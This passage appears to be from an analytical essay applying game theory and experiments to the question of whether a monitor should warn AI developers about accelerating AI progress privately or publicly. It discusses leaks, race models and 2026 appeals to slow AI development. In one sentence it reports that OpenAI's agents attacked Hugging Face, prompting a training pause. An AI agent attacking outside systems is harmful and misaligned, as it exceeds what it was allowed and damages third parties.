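A monitor can do better by writing to both developers itself. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds to Rubinstein's game a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can then take the risky action together without common knowledge, as long as messages rarely fail. If a monitor always warns both developers and each warning independently has a 10% chance of getting lost, a developer that receives one can be 90% sure that its rival has too, which is well above either threshold. Separate briefings are therefore weakest when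 recipients don't know whom else the monitor is briefing.

### What people do with common knowledge

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people wait for common knowledge before they take a joint risk. Their four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers who could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to work together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker buns. Working together paid more when conditions were good, but only if both partners chose it.

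The researchers varied what participants knew about each other. With private knowledge, a participant knew that conditions were good but not what the partner knew. With shared knowledge, a messenger also told the participant that the partner knew this, and in one version that the partner knew the participant knew. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone. In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas put cooperation at about 15% with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The rate with private knowledge stayed at about 15% when the researchers changed the payoffs or number of people.

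If developers behaved like these participants, a developer that slowed down would on average lose 1.25 after private briefings, gain 0.5 with shared knowledge, and gain 2.25 after a public announcement. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, so the rates may not apply to developers. The ranking of the three conditions probably still applies, because the payoffs gave participants the same reason developers have to care about what the other side knows.

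People also seem to understand how publicity affects what others know. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos of two people learning about an event publicly or privately. In one set, two security guards saw a coffee spill either in full view of each other or each from behind a bookshelf. The researchers then asked whether it was justified to credit a guard with a belief containing 18 layers of "knows that the other knows". Of those who had watched a public event, 89.5% agreed, compared with 17.5% for a private one. Nobody can hold 18 layers in mind, so participants apparently treated a public event as a shortcut to common knowledge.

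The 17.5% were mistaken, since neither hidden guard knew about the other. After a private briefing, a developer could make the same mistake by assuming that its rival knows what it knows, and then slow down alone.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) found that people often take risks of this kind. Its 802 participants played colleagues who arrived at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knew only their own arrival time and chose between the canteen and the office. Meeting in the canteen was best, but only if both arrived before 9:00. Both going to the office was nearly as good, and going to different places brought a large penalty.

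Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely go to the canteen, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't either, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go to the office for that reason. The same argument applies to every earlier arrival time, so the only strategy that never risks a mismatch is for both to go to the office every day. This is the same reasoning as in Rubinstein's game, but few participants followed it. They chose the canteen about 90% of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50.

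The mistakes cost the 680 participants recruited online most of their $10 starting bonus, leaving them with $2.36 on average. Two players who always went to the office and were fully confident would each have kept $9.80. Only 14% of pairs finished ten rounds with money left. Yet fewer than 4% of participants said afterwards that no arrival time was safe, and 89% said that arriving at 8:10 made it common knowledge that both were early enough. Some may have used "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

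In the canteen game, a participant who went to the office while the colleague went to the canteen also received the heavy penalty, so someone who understood the whole argument but doubted that the colleague did might have been right to choose the canteen. In the slowing game, a developer that races while its rival slows down faces no such penalty, so it has less reason to risk slowing down. Still, the experiment suggests that Rubinstein's prediction is too pessimistic about whether people will try to act, and that a developer might slow down alone after private confirmations.

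Common knowledge doesn't always produce the most coordination. *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants each chose a number from 1 to 7. If both chose 7, each got 13 points, and if both chose 1, each got 7. Someone who chose 7 while their partner chose 1 got only 1 point. After a few practice rounds, some groups were advised to choose 7, and these groups differed in what participants knew about their partner's advice. Participants chose 7 more often in every group that received the advice than in the group that didn't. Under some conditions, pairs coordinated more often when each merely knew that both knew about the advice than when the advice was common knowledge.

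Devetag and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their participants already knew the payoffs and needed only a hint about which number to choose, whereas Thomas's participants also had to learn whether working together was worthwhile. The result suggests that a monitor's telling each developer what its rival has heard may sometimes work as well as an announcement.

### Who needs to be in the room

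When developers are briefed together in a closed meeting, each knows that the others have heard the warning, so nobody has to confirm it afterward. If only two developers need to coordinate, a joint closed briefing works as well as a press conference, and the evidence can stay secret.

However, everyone who needs to act together has to attend the same meeting. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more than two players who meet publicly but never as a full group. If a monitor briefs Google and OpenAI together on Monday, then OpenAI and Anthropic together on Tuesday, all three know about the acceleration. But Google may not know that Anthropic knows, and OpenAI has to allow for Google's doubt.

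Developers missing from a confidential briefing can also make a slowdown not worth joining. Suppose Google and OpenAI each gain 3 from slowing down only if an absent third developer slows down too, and each lose 2 otherwise. If they think it has a 30% chance of slowing down, both race, even though they know everything about each other. The monitor can invite the third developer to the briefing. When the missing developers are numerous or unknown to the monitor, it may have to publish the evidence.

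Investors matter because delaying a model reduces revenue. If the evidence is secret, a laboratory's directors can't use it to justify the delay. Investors see only a company falling behind, and may press it to end the delay. Rivals who foresee this will think the laboratory less likely to keep to the slowdown, so the investors' ignorance lowers *q* even among developers who heard the same briefing.

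A government can quietly postpone its own project, but it usually needs legislators to pass a law restraining developers. Legislators answer to voters, and they would be asking those voters to accept slower growth or weaker national technology companies without being able to explain why. By contrast, a few laboratories could postpone their next training runs by several weeks without involving voters, and perhaps without explaining much to investors.

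### Racing after everyone has heard

Publication makes a joint slowdown possible but doesn't ensure it, because developers can have common knowledge that acceleration is real without having common knowledge that both will slow down. If each expects the other to race even after the announcement, each would lose 2 by slowing down, so both race and both expectations prove correct.

A recommendation can help recipients act together. Very few of Ziegler's groups ignored the manager's recommendations, and advice helped in every version of Devetag's experiment. But those participants had no history with their partners, whereas AI developers have competed for years and may expect the worst of each other.

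A cautious monitor might therefore assume worst-case selection, which Bergemann and Morris describe as the players settling on the equilibrium the sender likes least. In the slowing game as it stands, no announcement can guarantee slowing under this assumption, because racing is always an equilibrium. For that guarantee, the monitor needs some situations in which a developer would slow down whatever its rival did.

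Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, studied an investment game of this type and found that private information can beat public information under worst-case selection. The slowing game gives the same result with one addition. Let acceleration be severe in 10 of every 100 situations, meaning that racing has become so dangerous that slowing down is worth 5 more than before. A lone slower then gains 3 instead of losing 2. On average, slowing down now pays

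5 × (P(severe) + P(rival slows)) − 2

so a developer slows down if the two probabilities add up to more than 40%.

With a public message, worst-case selection means that each developer expects the other to race unless slowing down is worthwhile even for a developer that does it alone. Both therefore slow down only if the message leads them to believe that severe acceleration is more than 40% likely. The monitor can issue the message in all 10 severe situations and in 14 others, because the probability of severe acceleration given the message is then 10 in 24, or 42%. If the monitor issued it in more than 24 situations, each developer could expect the other to race, and both would ignore the message.

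With private messages, the monitor sends developer A the same strong warning in the same 24 situations, and A slows down regardless of what B does. The monitor sends B a weaker warning in those 24 situations and in 60 others. B can work out that acceleration is severe in 10 of the 84 situations in which it is warned (12%) and that A slows down in 24 of them (29%). The two percentages add up to just over 40%, so B slows down too, mainly because A might be slowing down.

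| Out of 100 situations | Public warning | Private warnings |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 24 | 24 |
| B slows down | 24 | 84 |
| Both slow down | 24 | 24 |

At this point, private messages have added slowdowns by B but no joint ones, though the monitor can take the chain further. B slows down in 60 of the 76 situations where A has no strong warning, which gives A enough reason to slow down in all 76. B then has reason to slow down in the remaining 16. In theory, both developers therefore slow down every time, without relying on a favourable equilibrium. This is Rubinstein's argument in reverse, with slowing down spreading instead of racing. It extends to every situation because the threshold is below one half.

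The first link requires only that B trust the monitor's rule and predict what A will do. Later links require more steps of reasoning than most of Bolander's participants managed. The chain also depends on each developer not knowing what the other has heard. In the 60 extra situations, B would race if it learned that A had received no strong warning, at least if the monitor had stopped at the first link.

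Developers could use the same logic openly. If Google slowed down first and OpenAI could see it, OpenAI would gain 3 by following, and Google could count on this when deciding to go first. Both the slowdown and any return to full speed would have to be visible, but rivals can't easily see what Anthropic's computers are doing during its six extra weeks of safety work.

### Whether news of acceleration slows anyone down

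All this assumes that developers would like to slow down together. In the slowing game, racing past a rival that has slowed down earns nothing. If it earns *g* instead, slowing down is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 2/(5 − *g*), which is 50% when *g* is 1 and 67% when *g* is 2. Once *g* is above 3, a developer races even if it is certain that its rival will slow down. Common knowledge can't make them slow down together then, even though both would be better off than if both raced.

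News of acceleration could raise *g*. If AI systems help to build their successors, a laboratory that gains a few months on its rivals may pull further ahead with each model. Developers who learn of the danger therefore also learn what they could gain by getting ahead. A monitor that expects the potential gain to influence them more than the danger has a reason not to tell them at all, unless someone can also enforce a slowdown.

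Race models address the narrower question of what happens when competitors learn about each other's capabilities. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. A team's score is its skill minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the probability of avoiding disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds another team winning.

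More teams and more enmity can both raise the danger. *Racing to the precipice* finds that the risk also increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, a result its abstract describes as surprising. In a simple case of the model that illustrates this, two teams have skills that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster.

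| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 33% |
| Both teams' skills | 42% |

Teams that know neither their own skill nor their rival's take full precautions, because cutting them would improve their chance of winning too little to be worth the danger. A team that knows only its own skill sets its safety at half that skill. When both skills are public, the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead. The probability of disaster is 90% with a lead of 0.1 and zero with a lead of 1 or more.

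Public information can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the competitors are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compare races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners on safety. This qualifies the earlier finding about information. They also found that, under most assumptions, a race is at least as dangerous when a small lead makes a bigger difference to who wins.

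These models concern news about rivals, which a warning of acceleration may not contain. A monitor could report that AI is speeding up research across the industry without saying who is ahead. METR's November report named Anthropic and gave its rate of progress, so it also gave rivals information about a competitor. In the models, such news is most dangerous when competitors are as close as the leading American developers are. However, *Racing to the precipice* assumes that teams can't agree to slow down and already know how dangerous the technology is. The models therefore don't show whether learning of the danger would persuade developers to cooperate.

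### Fission in 1939 and the appeals of 2026

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a chain reaction would be possible if each fission released enough neutrons. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested that physicists not publish such results. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, and in April estimated that each fission released more than three neutrons. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German military about a possible new explosive.

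Szilard then took a private route, helping draft a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. Einstein warned that powerful bombs might be possible, urged the government to stay in touch with the physicists and speed up their experiments, and pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up an advisory committee on uranium, which granted $6,000 for experiments. The effort stayed small until 1941, when the Americans expanded it in response to British findings. Meanwhile, Szilard had more success with secrecy. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold fission papers from their journals, though a Soviet physicist later took the silence as a sign of secret work.

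Evidence that a bomb might be feasible therefore encouraged military work in Germany after publication and in the United States after a private letter. In the slowing game, a government that expected Germany to race would have put *q* close to zero, whichever channel was used. But Einstein and Szilard were asking Roosevelt to speed up, as war was about to break out. Their letter is evidence that a private warning can start a programme, but it provides little evidence of what a private request to slow down would have done.

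In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Musk, who runs xAI, posted only that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

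The US government refused to slow the industry down. Within days of the essay, President Trump rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

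OpenAI's pledge fits the idea that a public first step makes it easier for others to follow, but accepting embedded evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a laboratory than slowing down. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be cautious. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

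Nobody made a comparable appeal in private to a similar group of developers, so there is no way to tell how much the publicity contributed. Altman might have made Amodei the same promise by phone, or they might have discussed it before the essay appeared. If approached privately, the administration might have agreed to more because it would not have appeared to give in to the labs, or it might have ignored the appeal.

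## Choosing how many recipients to tell

A monitor can choose an audience between one recipient and everyone, for example by briefing three developers out of six or giving a talk that only some of them attend. Economists who study central banks have worked out when a smaller audience is better. Central bank forecasts and monitors' warnings raise the same difficulty, because people who all rely on one published estimate all share its errors.

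### The weight that a published estimate gets

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who each choose a number instead of yes or no. Each wants the number to be close to the truth and close to what the others choose. For AI developers, it could be the weeks of safety work to add before the next model. The right number, θ, depends on how fast AI is accelerating. Each developer chooses

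(1 − r) × its estimate of θ + r × its estimate of the others' average choice

Here *r* is the weight on matching the others, between 0 and 1, and no longer the chance of a shared false alarm.

Each developer knows its own private estimate of θ and the estimate that the monitor has published. Both contain a random error. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the published estimate and β that of a private one. A developer that cared only about accuracy would give the published estimate a weight of α/(α + β), which is one half if the two are equally precise.

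Now suppose that every developer gives the published estimate a weight of *w* and its own estimate the rest. Each can predict part of the others' choices exactly, because it has read the same publication. It can't see their private estimates, but these centre on θ, so its best guess about them is its own best guess about θ. Its choice therefore consists of the published number, with weight *rw*, and its best guess about θ, with weight 1 − *rw*. Only a fraction β/(α + β) of that guess comes from private information, so

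1 − w = (1 − rw) × β/(α + β)

which gives

w = α / (α + β(1 − r))

With α = β and *r* = 0.5, each recipient gives the published estimate a weight of two thirds instead of one half. This is rational because the published estimate is the better guide to what the others will do.

Suppose the right amount of extra safety work is six weeks, the developers' own estimates average six, and the monitor mistakenly publishes an estimate of twelve. Developers that cared only about accuracy would add nine weeks on average, while developers that also wanted to match one another would add ten. If the monitor had published zero, those that cared only about accuracy would add three weeks, and those that also wanted to match would add two. The developers' own errors partly cancel out because some guess too high and others too low, but the monitor's error shifts every developer in the same direction.

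Developers who prefer to differ from one another rely too heavily on their private information instead, as Morris and Shin show for actions that are strategic substitutes. If each developer subtracts half of the choice it expects from the others from its own estimate, the published estimate gets only 40% of the total weight when α = β. Overreaction to a public announcement is therefore a drawback when each developer is more willing to slow down if others do, which is also when publicity is otherwise most useful.

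### When publication does harm

Morris and Shin measure harm by the average squared distance between the recipients' choices and the truth. Matching the others counts for nothing in this total, because in their model whatever one recipient gains by predicting the rest better, another loses. More precise private information always helps. A more precise published estimate does harm when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

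Improving a poor estimate can do harm only if recipients care more about matching each other than about the truth (*r* above one half). The improvement then makes them rely on the estimate more, and the harm from that extra reliance outweighs the benefit of greater accuracy.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that this condition rarely holds. The right-hand side is at most one eighth, reached at *r* = 3/4, so the condition requires private information to be at least eight times as precise as the published estimate. At *r* = 5/8 or 7/8, it must be almost eleven times as precise. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on data than any private forecaster.

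The factor of eight applies to a monitor deciding whether to improve an estimate it already publishes. Svensson also worked out the comparison for a monitor deciding whether to publish at all. Silence is better than publication when α is less than β(2*r* − 1). Private information therefore has to be more than twice as precise as the published estimate at *r* = 3/4, but only more than 1.25 times as precise at *r* = 0.9. Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply under the same title, accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that the threshold for publishing at all matters more for a decision to disclose, and that it can be quite high when *r* is close to 1. If the published estimate is at least as precise as the private ones, publishing is always better than silence in the original model.

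Anthropic is unlikely to have an estimate eight times as precise as METR's, because METR calculated the change in Anthropic's rate of progress from Anthropic's own data. METR's 95% interval for that change ran from 1.5 to 2.8, a width of 1.3. An estimate eight times as precise would have errors about 2.8 times smaller, so its interval would be about 0.46 wide. An estimate twice as precise would have an interval about 0.9 wide. Anthropic could have an eightfold advantage in precision over an expert panel that sees only public benchmarks, since these leave out unreleased models.

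But θ describes conditions that all developers share, and a laboratory learns little about its rivals from its own records. A monitor with access to several laboratories could easily know more than any of them about the pace of the whole industry. The eightfold condition therefore seems unlikely to be met for warnings about the industry. A laboratory's information might well be twice as precise as that of a monitor that relies on public data, however, and if *r* is high, such a monitor has some reason to hold back.

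Svensson's argument also assumes that everyone's errors are independent. Morris and colleagues give an example with *r* = 0.5 in which a central bank has two equally noisy sources, and the error in one also affects what recipients privately believe. Compared with using the independent source alone, averaging both sources halves the error variance of the bank's estimate but raises the recipients' average squared error from 0.35 to 0.39. Svensson replied that the bank should use both sources if the shared one is reliable enough.

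Laboratories and monitors may share errors of this kind. If both rely on staff who overestimate how much AI speeds them up, the published figure will seem to confirm what the laboratories already thought. A monitor might then help more by publishing evidence the laboratories lack than by averaging their polls into its own estimate.

### The industry's pace and the gaps between developers

A monitor may not want to measure harm as Morris and Shin do. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks’ disclosures*, split the loss into two parts, how far the recipients' choices are from one another and how far their average is from the truth. The second part has a weight of λ. Silence is then better than publication when

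α/β < λ − 2(1 − r)

Setting λ to 1 gives the threshold from the original model. At *r* = 3/4, a monitor with λ = 0.5 should always publish. One with λ = 2 should publish only if its estimate is at least 1.5 times as precise as the developers' own.

A monitor has a low λ if it cares mainly about gaps between developers, such as one racing ahead while the others slow down, and a high λ if it cares mainly about the industry's overall pace. A shared mistake is more harmful to a monitor with a high λ. Morris and Shin work out the extreme case of a sender that cares only about the average choice. If there are six developers, and the published and private estimates are equally precise, this sender would want each developer to give the published estimate a weight of one seventh, because the six private errors would largely cancel out. At *r* = 0.5, the developers would instead give it a weight of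 two thirds. Morris and Shin call this example simplistic because it assumes that private errors are independent, which may not be true of AI laboratories.

### Telling part of the audience

A sender can also limit overreaction by telling only some recipients, rather than staying silent. In *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (working paper 2006, published 2008), Cornand and Heinemann let the sender choose what share of recipients to tell. Those recipients all get the same message, and it is common knowledge among them, as in a joint closed briefing. The rest rely on their own information.

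Telling fewer developers reduces overreaction in two ways. Those who don't hear the message can't be misled by its errors, and those who hear it rely on it less, because it is a weaker guide to what everyone else will do. If the sender tells a share *P* of developers, the informed ones give the message a weight of α/(α + β(1 − *rP*)). With α = β and *r* = 0.5, telling half the developers instead of all of them lowers this weight from 67% to 57%. The average weight across all developers, informed or not, falls to 29%.

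Using Morris and Shin's measure of harm, Cornand and Heinemann show that the best share is

P* = (α + β) / (3rβ)

or everyone, if this comes to more than 1. The sender should always tell everyone if *r* is below one third, or if its estimate is at least twice as precise as the recipients' own. The table applies their formulas at *r* = 3/4, with the average squared error under silence set to 100%.

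| Monitor's precision relative to a developer's | Error if all hear the estimate | Best share to tell | Error at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 133% | 50% | 96% |
| One quarter | 125% | 56% | 92% |
| One half | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Equal | 68% | 89% | 67% |
| Double | 41% | 100% | 41% |

Briefing only some of the developers helps most when the monitor knows much less than they do. If the monitor's information is half as precise as theirs, publishing it is no better than silence, but briefing two thirds of the developers cuts the error by a sixth. If it is equally precise, leaving any developers out has almost no benefit. The model has a very large number of recipients, so these shares are only a rough guide for six developers.

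Cornand and Heinemann also prove that a sender that tells the best share of recipients should always be as precise as it can. If the monitor that is half as precise as the developers blurred its estimate to one quarter of their precision and published it, the error would rise to 125%, compared with 83% if it gave the exact estimate to two thirds of the developers.

In that comparison, everyone sees the same blurred number. Baeriswyl and Cornand study another kind of vagueness, in which each recipient interprets the wording differently, and show that it can work exactly as well as limiting the audience. With α = β, telling half the developers has the same effect as telling all of them in wording so vague that each developer's error in interpreting it has twice the variance of the monitor's own error. They prefer vague wording because the media quickly spread whatever a central bank tells a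 few people and because it is unfair to withhold important information from some market participants.

Imprecise language would be a bigger problem for a monitor of AI acceleration. A government that plans to act when AI doubles the pace of research needs to know whether the estimated speedup is above or below twofold. A laboratory that would rather not slow down could also interpret an imprecise message in the way that suits it, whereas the recipients in the model try to interpret the message correctly.

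Cornand and Heinemann list several ways for central banks to reach only some of the market: speeches that aren't broadcast, interviews with a few journalists, meetings with a small number of banks, and data buried deep in a website. They also consider whether recipients would pass the message on. Sharing it helps others predict the average choice, so the person who shares it loses an advantage. In their simulations, a recipient's expected payoff falls as the audience grows beyond the best share, provided that the message is more precise than private information or *r* is below two thirds. Even so, a larger group contains more people who might leak.

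The case for partial publicity depends on the sender not valuing coordination for its own sake. A monitor that wants a joint slowdown does value it, because if some developers aren't told, the others may not slow down, as in the slowing game.

### How people weigh public signals

*Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013) reports an experiment in which participants played a game where the best choice was a weighted average of the true state and what they expected others to choose. Each participant received private and public signals. On average, participants gave the public signal more weight than the private one, and the gap grew when matching others counted for more. But they gave the public signal less weight than the theory predicts. Cornand and Heinemann conclude that people underestimate how much a public signal reveals about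 other people's beliefs.

This shortfall could remove the harm. Suppose that *r* = 3/4, the monitor is one quarter as precise as the developers, and each developer assumes its rivals care only about accuracy. Each developer then gives the published estimate a weight of 32%, compared with 50% if everyone reasoned fully. The average squared error is 87% of its level under silence, instead of 125%, so publication helps. But developers may reason further than participants in an experiment do, which would bring the harm back.

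Baeriswyl and Cornand compared limited audiences with vague wording in an experiment with students. In the first treatment, every participant received a private signal and a public one, as in Morris and Shin's model. In the second, only some received the public signal. In the third, everyone received it with a separate random error added for each person. In the 2012 draft, they reported that limiting the audience and adding errors both reduced overreaction by as much as the theory predicts. The abstract of the published version (2014) puts both reductions below the prediction.

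The experiment therefore gives a monitor no strong reason to prefer a small audience to vague wording. It may also make vague wording look more effective than it would be in practice, because a participant whose signal contains an added error still receives a definite number, while a developer that reads a vague report has to decide what it means.

### Informing a single recipient

*Information Design in Smooth Games* (Smolin and Yamashita, 2022) describes an investment game in which it is best to inform only one recipient. Several investors decide how much to put into a project of unknown quality, and each unit invested lowers the return on all the others, so investments are strategic substitutes. To maximize total profit, the sender tells one investor exactly how good the project is and tells the others nothing, however many investors there are.

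A small example with three investors shows why. The return per unit is the project's quality minus total investment, and quality is equally likely to be 8 or 16.

| Who learns the quality | Total investment if quality is 8 | Total investment if quality is 16 | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Everyone | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| One investor | 7 | 11 | 31 |

If nobody knows the quality, the investors put too much into a poor project and lose money. If all of them know it, each invests heavily in a good project, ignoring what this costs the others. With one informed investor, total investment still rises with quality, but less sharply. Information can't change the average amount invested, which is 9 in every row, so the sender can only influence how investment varies with quality.

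The informed investor gets all the extra profit, earning 13 on average. The other two earn 9 each, the same as if nobody knew the quality and less than the 10 they would each earn if everyone did. The advantage of informing only one investor instead of all of them grows with the number of investors. Telling one always raises total profit by a quarter of the variance in quality, compared with telling nobody. Telling everyone raises it by 19% of the variance with three investors and only 9% with nine.

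A monitor would share this objective only if recipients' efforts interfered with each other, for example if the British and American institutes would otherwise both pay for the same test. It would not share it when it wants several developers to slow down together. Smolin and Yamashita note that the same scheme would suit a trade association that wanted to raise its members' combined profits, and they compare it to collusion.

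A sender that wants recipients' predictions to be as far apart as possible can tell half of them everything and the other half nothing. Telling only some recipients, which limits overreaction in one setting, can therefore create the most disagreement in another. A monitor hoping for an international agreement would want governments' estimates to be close together, which is a reason to tell all of them.

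### Public recommendations with private evidence

A monitor can also make part of its message public and keep the rest private. Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, call a channel semi-private if everyone sees what the sender recommends to each recipient, but each recipient also receives information that the others don't see. For example, a monitor could publicly ask six developers to add six weeks of safety work, then show each one only the evidence from its own laboratory.

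If the monitor made its recommendations public but kept the evidence confidential, each developer would know what its rivals had been asked to do. That would remove one source of doubt about whether they will slow down too, though some doubt would remain because the developer wouldn't know how convincing their evidence was. Laboratories might also share more data with a monitor that kept the details from competitors. But public recommendations rule out the private schemes that spread false alarms among developers, because each developer could see when it was the only one warned.

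Shaki and colleagues also allow for recipients who reject a recommendation together. In their model, a scheme is stable if no group, up to a chosen size, can make every member better off by switching actions together. A recommendation that no AI laboratory would reject alone might still fail if two of them agreed to ignore it. A computer can find the best stable scheme efficiently if the recipients fall into a few types and only a fixed number can switch together. Without a limit on that number, the problem is NP-hard, though this hardly matters for six developers.

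These results concern how to compute the best scheme, and they don't establish that a semi-private channel would slow AI development more than an announcement would. The best scheme is the one that maximises the sender's own payoff. In one example, a drug company tries to win approval from a committee of the US Food and Drug Administration. Its payoff is 2 if the committee approves a safe drug, 1 if it approves an unsafe one and 0 if it rejects the drug. A laboratory that briefs governments about its own progress may have similar incentives. An independent monitor should count a wrong decision as a loss, so it would have no reason to use a scheme designed to get an unsafe drug approved.

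## Planning for leaks

The private schemes in the earlier sections work only while recipients don't know what the monitor has told the others. But recipients may talk to one another or to the press, so a monitor that briefs confidentially needs to plan for leaks.

### When recipients compare messages

In the investment game, a monitor using private messages warns both developers when acceleration is real, but only one when the alarm is false. Developers that compare messages can therefore spot a false alarm, and as Ziegler notes, the monitor then can't get anyone to act on it.

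In the example with *x* = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, at least one developer slowed down in 80% of the cases without acceleration when the monitor used private messages, compared with 44.4% when it used public ones. If the developers compare messages before acting with probability *c*, the 80% falls to 80% × (1 − *c*). Private messages keep their advantage only if *c* is below 44%.

Even a one-way leak can remove the advantage of confidential briefings. Suppose developer B always sees A's message, but A never sees B's. B then ignores every false alarm sent to B alone, and only those sent to A still work. At least one developer slows down in 40% of the cases, so the monitor would have done better to publish.

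Developers who compare messages do less harm to a monitor that never deliberately issues false alarms. If the monitor relies on a single measurement, both developers get the same message, so they learn nothing new about acceleration by comparing. Comparing might even help them slow down together, because each would learn that its rival was also warned.

However, developers may not be honest with each other. Ziegler points out that when actions are complements, a recipient that is considering acting wants the other to act too. A developer in this position might claim to have a warning when it has none. When actions are substitutes, it would rather act alone, so it might deny having a warning. Developers would therefore learn more from a leaked document than from talking to each other.

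### Overlapping channels

Many arrangements between complete privacy and publication let some recipients see part of what others see. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) models these as a set of channels, each of which reaches some of the recipients. One recipient information-dominates another if it sees at least the channels the other sees.

"Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion" says that one receiver dominates another if it sees everything the other sees. The paper proves that one arrangement is at least as good for the sender as another, whatever the prior and the payoffs, if and only if every dominating pair in the first is also a dominating pair in the second. Suppose a monitor briefs Google, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute separately. If none of them talk to each other, there are no dominating pairs. If Google passes everything to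 OpenAI, OpenAI dominates Google. If the monitor publishes instead, each of the three dominates the other two, which makes six pairs. Separate briefings without leaks are therefore at least as good for the monitor as briefings with the Google leak, which are at least as good as publication.

If the British institute leaks to Google instead, one pair again dominates, but it is a different pair. Which leak does more harm therefore depends on whose actions the monitor most wants to influence.

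This ranking is consistent with the advantage of public messages when actions are complements, because a monitor with private channels can still send everyone the same message under a rule they all know and trust.

A sender can still reach each recipient privately over overlapping channels, as long as no recipient reads every channel that another reads. The sender splits each message so that only the intended recipient can put it together. Say a monitor has six developers to warn and four mailing lists, and each developer reads a different pair of lists. To reach the developer that reads lists 1 and 2, the monitor tosses a coin and posts the result, heads or tails, on list 1. On list 2 it posts the same result if the message is "slow down" and the opposite result if it is "carry on". The other developers read at most one of these two lists, so they see at most a random word. The same method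 works when messages are split across more lists, so ten lists would be enough to send private messages to 150 recipients if each read a different set of five.

The method protects against people who eavesdrop on a channel, but not against recipients who share what they were sent. If a developer passes everything it received to a rival, the rival has both halves of the message and knows at least as much about it as the developer does.

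The same test applies to networks in which each recipient sees its own message and those of its neighbours. If four or more governments form a circle and each shares its message with the two next to it, none dominates another, and the monitor can do as well as it could if every message stayed private. If they all share with Washington instead, Washington dominates each of them. A single recipient that sees every message can therefore restrict the monitor more than extensive sharing among the others.

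A monitor might even tell a few people in the hope that they will tell others. Zhang (2024), in *Persuasion in Networks*, asks whether a sender can do better this way than by using public signals. In the model, the audience is very large and contains believers, who would act without further evidence, and sceptics, who wouldn't. The sender chooses a small number of people to tell, and recipients pass the message on only if it persuades them to act.

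The sender would prefer to reach sceptics more often than believers, because unfavourable evidence can put believers off. But word of mouth reaches both groups equally if they are equally well connected. In that case, public signals are at least as good as any alternative for a sender that values each additional person who acts at least as much as the previous one. The same is true if people mostly know others who share their views, or if believers are better connected. If sceptics are much better connected, the sender can do better than with public signals.

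Word of mouth can also suit a risk-averse sender, who prefers a reliable moderate response to a gamble between a large response and none. Suppose a monitor always warns when acceleration is real and never when it isn't, and a believer initially puts the chance of acceleration at 60%. If the monitor publishes its warnings, a believer who hears nothing lowers that estimate to zero. If warnings reach only a third of the audience, a believer who hears nothing lowers it to 50%, which is just enough to act in Zhang's model. Compared with publishing, word of mouth leads more people to act when acceleration isn't real, but fewer people hear the warning when it is.

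### How many people can keep a secret

Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks within a month is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is about 10% for 5 recipients, 55% for 40 and 95% for 150.

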